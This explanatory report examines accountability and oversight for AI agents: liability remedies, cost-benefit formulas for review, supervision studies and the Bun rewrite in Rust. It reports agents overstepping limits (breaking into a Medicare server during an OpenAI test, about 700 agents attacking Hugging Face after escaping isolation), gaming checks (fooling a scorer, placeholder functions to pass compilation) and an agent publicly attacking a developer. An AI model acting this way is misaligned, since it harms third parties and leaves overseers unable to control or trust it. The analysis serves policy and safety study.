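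The operator also shared the file that described the agent's personality. The file included instructions to have strong opinions and the line "Don't stand down." But the agent could edit the file, and the operator couldn't say where some of the lines had come from. The file is probably the best explanation for the attack, and it suggests that the attack could have happened without anyone intending it. It also weakens any claim that the attack was unforeseeable, since an agent told to push back against people might well do so in public. The agent's own post explains much less, since a model can write an angry justification for almost anything.

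Nobody is known to have paid Shambaugh anything. He lost time and had to defend his reputation. To sue for defamation, he would first have needed to identify the operator. AB 316 would stop the operator from blaming the agent in a Californian court, but only if Shambaugh could sue the operator. The EU directive wouldn't help much either, because it doesn't cover damage to reputation and it excludes free software developed outside commercial activity.

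The agent published an apology, but only the operator could make sure it stopped. According to Shambaugh, the operator left it running for six days after the attack and didn't explain why. After the agent reported the criticism, the operator's only advice was to respond more professionally.

The news site Ars Technica then covered the story in an article with quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. The site withdrew the article, and its editor apologised under his own name. Both publications contained false or unfair material that a model had written, but only the article had a publisher whom Shambaugh could contact and readers could hold responsible.

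### The agent in the Medicare portal

The agent that broke into the Australian website was running in an internal test at OpenAI, without a public model's usual safeguards. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* ("OpenAI admits mistakes in its response to the infiltration of the Australian health system"), its task was to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in communities in Victoria.

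Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. Early on June 19, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then turned to a website with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. It found that the server would run commands sent through the public page without a password. It read program files and settings, listed the files on the server, and created a small test file.

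OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff found the email a day and a half later and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent, so the government's own procedures added to the delay.

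OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter, so they wrote to technical people instead of ministers. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have found the breach if OpenAI hadn't sent the email.

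OpenAI was therefore the only party that could explain the breach, and it could decide whether to do so. Some of its account is still hard to check. The email said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords, but Dinheiro Vivo lists credentials among the things the agent consulted. The government's own review might settle this, but ministers published only its recommendations when they responded to it in November. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a report in the Guardian that OpenAI had used AI to help write the email.

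No source reports any fine or compensation. Bot Mutiny, again citing the Guardian, says that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which its publisher edited partly with AI, says the federal police hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. A prosecution would have been difficult anyway, because hacking offences generally require a person to intend to gain access and to know it is unauthorised, and Kwon described the breach as accidental. The EU's new directive wouldn't have covered a case like this either, since the model wasn't on the market and only individuals can claim under the directive.

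OpenAI bore some of the costs. Information Age reports that the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents, and that it had notified more than 100 organisations around the world. Australian taxpayers paid for the overnight investigation at Services Australia, a taskforce and the government review. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct consequences minor, since there was no sign that the agent had obtained anyone's personal details.

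Much more changed after this case than after the attack on Shambaugh. OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), the company is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Kwon told the inquiry that the monitoring had let OpenAI tell the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. That warning came much faster, but the hack also means OpenAI's agents were still breaking into government systems a week before the hearing.

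The inquiry's early advice was to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its own review. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027 with mandatory reporting and a regulator that can impose significant penalties (Reuters, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). Until then, companies can choose whether to report what their agents do. Both OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome a law requiring them to report it.

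### Making the right party pay attention

Many proposed remedies try to give companies a stronger reason to prevent harm. If an agent has a probability $p$ of causing damage worth $H$, the expected damage per job is $pH$. The company's own expected bill is smaller:

$$\text{expected bill} = p \times q \times \min(H, A)$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the victim finds out who was responsible and proves it, and $A$ is the most the company can pay.

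Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 million of damage on each job, so the expected damage is $100 per job. If only one victim in five can prove a case and the company has only $250,000, its expected bill is $5 per job. The company then has no financial reason to take a precaution that costs $40 per job, even one that would remove the risk entirely. The bill would rise to $25 if every victim could prove a case, or to $20 if the company could pay in full. The precaution is worth buying only if both changes are made, which raises the bill to $100.

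**Agent identifiers and logs** would raise $q$. An identifier would link an agent to a responsible person or company, as a number plate links a car to its keeper. Shambaugh could then have found the operator even if the operator had stayed silent. The main objection is that people who want to avoid responsibility wouldn't register, and websites can't always tell an unregistered agent from a person. Compulsory registration would also make it harder for people with good reasons for anonymity to stay anonymous. Logs have a similar weakness, because the company that keeps them may be the only one able to search them.

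Mandatory reporting deals with that problem directly, at least for companies that obey. One of the Australian recommendations would give companies that report promptly some legal protection, modelled on existing rules that limit how agencies can use reports of cyber incidents. This would make companies more likely to report but weaken the penalty for what they report.

Under **strict liability**, a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. This also raises $q$, because victims no longer have to prove carelessness, and it covers harm that is nobody's fault. The objection is that careful developers would pay for accidents they couldn't reasonably have prevented, and might withhold useful products or leave the market to a few rich companies. That objection is strongest for general-purpose models, since a developer doesn't control what every customer does with them. It is much weaker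 for an agent that the developer itself runs, as in the Medicare case.

**Compulsory insurance** raises $A$. It would also reward precautions if insurers charged less for agents with narrow permissions or good records, as they do for careful drivers. But insurers have little past data for setting prices, and the losses may not be independent, because a fault in one popular model could affect a million agents at once. In late 2025, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from business policies.

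**Limited legal personality** would let an agent own money and let a victim sue it, roughly as people can sue a company. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the Commission consider this status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Over 150 experts signed an open letter against it the following year. They worried mainly that manufacturers would use it to escape liability, because a firm could give its agent $1,000 and let it cause $1 million of damage. The law could require each agent to hold enough money to cover likely claims, but compulsory insurance would do the same without creating a new kind of legal person. The comparison with companies is also incomplete, because a fine on a company affects managers and shareholders who can change what it does, while a fine on an agent affects nobody unless someone else loses money.

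Making **named people** responsible for a model's decisions could add personal consequences that financial penalties alone don't. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to matter. The Australian government is considering an offence that would apply to the company instead, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A company would commit the offence if its model did harm and the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors wouldn't need to show that anyone intended the harm, so the offence could apply to cases like the Medicare breach, depending on what courts consider reasonable.

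The objection to naming an owner is that the company may choose a junior employee to take the blame. At the candle shop, an assistant who receives a copy of every refund decision but can't change the agent's instructions would be the wrong person to name. The shop's owner should answer for the agent's decisions because she can narrow its permissions, pay the customer and switch it off.

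## How far should a model be left to act alone?

An owner can sensibly leave a job to an agent when checking the work would be a greater burden than the mistakes it would catch. That depends on the job as much as on the model. In May 2026, dozens of agents rewrote a large program in 11 days under one engineer, who could check the result against a huge set of existing tests. In July, about 700 agents in an OpenAI test joined an attack on another company, though nobody had asked them to.

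### When does checking pay?

Suppose an agent gets a job right with probability $p$ and a review catches an error with probability $d$. An error that gets through costs $L$, and the review costs $c$. Review pays when

$$(1-p) \times d \times L > c$$

The left side is the loss that a review prevents on average. Say the candle shop's agent gets 95% of bulk orders right, a wrong order costs $2,000, and a review catches 80% of errors and takes $40 of the owner's time. Each review then prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × 2,000, or $80, which is more than the $40 it costs. If the agent improves to 99%, the same review prevents an average loss of only $16. Reviews would then be worth their cost only for orders where a mistake costs more than $5,000.

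Here are some other jobs in the shop, with invented figures and the same 80% chance of catching an error:

| Job | Success rate | Cost of a mistake | Cost of review | Loss prevented per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a customer the opening hours | 99% | $5 | $1 | $0.04 |
| Deciding a $50 refund | 95% | $50 | $5 | $2 |
| Placing a bulk order | 95% | $2,000 | $40 | $80 |
| Choosing a three-year lease | 80% | $100,000 | $500 | $16,000 |

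The agent can handle the first two jobs alone. The owner can also use the formula to set a spending limit. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time, a $40 review is worth paying for only when a mistake would cost more than $1,000, so she could let the agent place orders below that amount without asking.

Even when review is worthwhile, it may be better for a person to do the job. Errors that the review misses in the lease decision cause an average loss of 0.2 × 0.2 × $100,000, or $4,000. If the owner could choose a lease herself for less than $4,500, counting her time and her own likely mistakes, she should do so.

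### How the four gaps change the answer

The owner doesn't know $p$ when the work is new to the agent, and scores on other tasks don't predict it well. She can estimate it by checking every job for a while. If the error rate is $e$, the chance of $n$ jobs in a row without a mistake is $(1-e)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $e \approx 3/n$, so after $n$ jobs without a mistake she can be fairly confident that the error rate is below $3/n$.

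Reviewing bulk orders is no longer worthwhile once the error rate falls below 2.5%, but it would take about 120 orders without an error to establish that. A shop that places two a week would need more than a year, and a new version of the model could make the old record misleading. A person also starts with an unknown error rate but can improve quickly during the trial if they learn from a single correction, whereas an agent improves only if its notes include the lesson.

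Long jobs lower $p$, as the evidence on time horizons shows. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting through each hour without a serious mistake, its chance of getting through eight hours is 66%. A review at the end also comes too late to save the work that followed an early error. In the simulated vending business, one false belief about a delivery could ruin the rest of the run, so an early check would have helped far more than a late one. The owner should also find out whether failures are concentrated in one kind of job, which pass^k can help to reveal. If they are, she can review only that kind.

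When an agent has to act quickly, there is no time to review its decisions first. The owner can only set limits beforehand, such as the rule that takes down a sold-out listing, or check afterwards and cancel what she can.

The person who decides whether to review may not be the one who bears $L$. If customers can recover only a small part of their losses from the shop, the owner may save money by skipping a review that prevents twice as much loss as it costs.

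### Where the formula misleads

The formula treats a 1 in 100 chance of losing $2,000 as equal to a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $2 million, since both cost $20 on average. A small shop can absorb the first loss, but the second would bankrupt it, so it could never earn the money back. If the harm is a death, no payment can undo it. Rare disasters are also the hardest risks to measure, because showing that an error happens less than once in 100,000 jobs takes about 300,000 jobs without that error. For actions that nobody can reverse, it is safer to first restrict what the agent can do, then apply the formula only to what it is still allowed to do.

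The formula also covers only one job at a time, while many businesses may use copies of the same model. Suppose 1,000 shops each have a 1% chance of a $10,000 mistake this year. If the mistakes are independent, about ten shops will make one, and the total loss will be around $100,000. If they all come from one shared fault, there is a 99% chance of no loss and a 1% chance that every shop is hit, for a total of $10 million. The average loss is the same, but an insurer or supplier that could easily cover $100,000 might not survive a $10 million loss.

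Shared faults also weaken review. Two reviewers who each catch 80% of errors will together catch 96% if their misses are independent, but still only 80% if they miss the same errors. An owner who asks a copy of the agent's own model to check its work should expect a result somewhere in between.

The value of $d$ isn't fixed either. People tend to miss things they seldom see. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Similarly, a person who checks an agent's work might catch a smaller share of its errors as the agent improves and errors become rarer.

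### How people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code, its programming agent, and with agents that customers had built on its models. New users let Claude Code carry out every action without approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds.

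Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. That is a reasonable way to reduce the work of reviewing, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Anthropic later reported average Claude Code use of 20 hours a week, and few people could check every action carefully for that long.

The longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, with no jump when new models came out. Anthropic infers that existing models could handle more independence than people gave them. But trust can grow steadily whether or not the agent deserves it, and Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the agent. Data from its own staff are better evidence. Between August and December 2025, their success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while their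 interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

Anthropic also had Claude classify almost a million individual actions by customers' agents. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of them, which is probably too high because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, but that is still about 8,000. People were involved in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks but only 67% in the most complex. If agents fail more often on complex tasks, reviewing those tasks should prevent more loss, so less human involvement makes sense only if review also takes much more effort or mistakes matter less.

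Nearly half of these actions were in software engineering, where a person can often run the program to see whether it works. In law or medicine, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it. Reviewing the agent's work then takes nearly as much effort as doing the job, so the agent saves little unless someone accepts its answers unchecked.

OpenAI's researchers also help their agents a lot. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents might have finished some of these tasks without help, but a success rate that counts them all overstates what an agent can do alone. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 working days of agent time for every day they worked. If review took a tenth of the agents' running time, it would take each person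 about two and a half hours a day.

### Reviewers who can't keep up

Programmers normally ask a colleague to check a change before adding it to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that told its staff in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of changes they submitted. The company reached this target in April 2026, when the average active developer submitted 44 changes, up from 21 a month in early 2025.

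The number of changes had grown 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to check. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved twice as many without commenting.

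Despite this, developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes. Perhaps the reviews they dropped had never caught much, or the AI reviewers caught enough to replace them. He and his colleagues warn that counting the changes developers undo misses hidden defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The researchers found no sudden collapse in quality. This is useful evidence, but they can't tell whether the company now misses more errors.

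Review is also limited in many open-source projects, where anyone can propose a change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically eight percentage points lower, although this gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. For changes from contributors who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. Only about 50% of these contributors' changes were reviewed in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so agents can't account for the whole difference.

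*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most code changes people made with AI help went through without explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code they were changing got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than the project's core members. The reverse was true when people worked without AI. These contributors seem more likely to make mistakes in code they don't know, so by the formula their changes deserve more checking.

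### A million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program for running JavaScript, with over 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. The change added just over a million lines, and nobody could have read every one with care. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, one person would need 2,500 hours to read them, which is more than a year of full-time work.

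Sumner first spent three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, at least two others looked for reasons the translation was wrong, and another made corrections. The reviewing copies saw the new code but not the reasoning behind it. At the peak, about 64 copies worked at once. Sumner watched the process for most of the 11 days and read some of the code, but when something went wrong he usually changed Claude's instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

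The agents did need watching. Within the first two minutes of the full run, some were interfering with one another's unsaved work, so Sumner banned the commands that caused it. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, agents replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. He then told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

Most importantly, Bun already had tests, with over a million individual checks, that worked whichever language Bun was written in. Sumner merged the new code only when it passed all of them on every supported system. The tests made review easy and $d$ high, and merging the code didn't yet release it to the public, so an error at that stage would have done little harm. The tests still missed 19 known faults that the rewrite introduced, mostly where code looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.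 All 19 have since been fixed. The rewrite also fixed 128 older bugs.

The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. His account isn't independent, because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used one of Anthropic's models before its release. But Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code and found that it was running the Rust version.

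The guide, the tests and Sumner kept the project together, so no single agent had to stay coherent for 11 days. Each agent did a small job that others could check. A shop could use the same approach to build a new website, but not to choose a supplier, because the shop has no set of tests to distinguish a good supplier from a bad one.

### Should anyone build a fully autonomous agent?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that risk grows as people hand over more control. It describes five levels of autonomy. At the first, a program only displays the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer has written. At the third, it chooses which tools to use and how, and at the fourth, whether to keep going. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. Up to the fourth level, developers decide what code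 the agent can use and can block dangerous actions. An agent that writes its own code might get around those limits in ways developers didn't foresee.

They compare this with a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported over 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. Nuclear war is the clearest case where $L$ is too large for any measured success rate to justify skipping review.

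Mitchell and colleagues accept that more autonomous agents can be more helpful, but find no clear benefit in full autonomy. The Bun rewrite is a test of this claim because its agents wrote and ran code all day. They were fully autonomous according to the paper's table of levels, but probably not according to the definition in its text. That definition requires code that goes "beyond predefined constraints", and Sumner restricted the agents' commands, memory and access to other processes. A ban would be better based on the text's definition, because forbidding agents to write code at all would rule out much useful work that people can check.

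Another approach, which fits the formula well, is for the owner to choose a level of autonomy for each kind of job. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), whose scheme Anthropic cites, define five levels by the role left to the user, who can be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In the shop, an operator writes to customers herself and has the agent correct her spelling. A collaborator shares the writing with it. A consultant answers the agent's questions about which candles to discount, and an approver hears from it only before a large refund. An observer watches the log and can switch the agent off. But people don't always perform the role they are given, and an approver who approves everything without reading it has less influence than an attentive observer.

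Others would base a model's freedom to act alone on its measured reliability, as people do with many machines. Anthropic's position is close to this. It opposes rules that require a person to approve every action, because they would slow the work without necessarily making it safer, and gives more weight to whether people can monitor an agent and step in. This approach is right for frequent jobs with small, reversible mistakes, because the owner can count the errors and adjust.

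The comparison with machines doesn't hold when a single failure could be a disaster. Aviation regulators accept a system whose failure could destroy an airliner only if the chance of that failure is no more than roughly one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers calculate this from the known failure rates of parts and from backups that fail independently, rather than by flying billions of hours. A language model has no parts with known failure rates, and a second copy of it isn't an independent backup. Until someone finds another way to establish such low failure rates, Mitchell and colleagues have the stronger case about decisions that could kill people.

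### Do the gaps keep models safe?

An incident in July 2026 is the best test so far of whether a model that loses track of what it is doing could still carry out a long, harmful plan. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

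Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. METR thinks the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how this program worked. The agents divided up the work and proposed rules to avoid duplicating it. One agent took over from the one that had started the exchange and came to coordinate hundreds of others. Together they did things that none could have done alone. A group can therefore keep to a plan for days, even if its members can't, as long as they share a record. The Bun rewrite worked for much the same reason, but an engineer had chosen its goal.

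The incident doesn't show that one agent can stay coherent for that long. It also doesn't show that agents can keep to a goal of their own for months, because OpenAI had given them all the same immediate aim of passing the test. Much of the activity ended when many of the agents' runs stopped on July 12. METR doesn't know why they stopped, so it's unclear how long the group would have kept working together. The records were also incomplete, and METR relied on AI agents it calls "often-unreliable" to read most of them. Its short investigation didn't establish whether earlier training had encouraged the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants full inquiries into such incidents, which could take weeks or months, to trace root causes of this kind.

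The agents' mistakes may even have led to more harm. Within hours they had found an easy way to cheat, but many believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got their answers. METR understands that the program made no such check, so the easy way would have worked. More accurate agents might have cheated quietly and left Hugging Face alone.

The other gaps offered little protection. Slow reactions matter in a computer game, but most computer systems don't change while a model thinks. The threat of a bad score didn't restrain every agent, since some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Reading all 70,000 messages and files at 30 seconds each would take a person over 580 hours, so anyone running agents on this scale can't rely on human review alone. Before the run starts, they have to limit what the agents can reach and set up software that stops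 the run if an agent gets past those limits.
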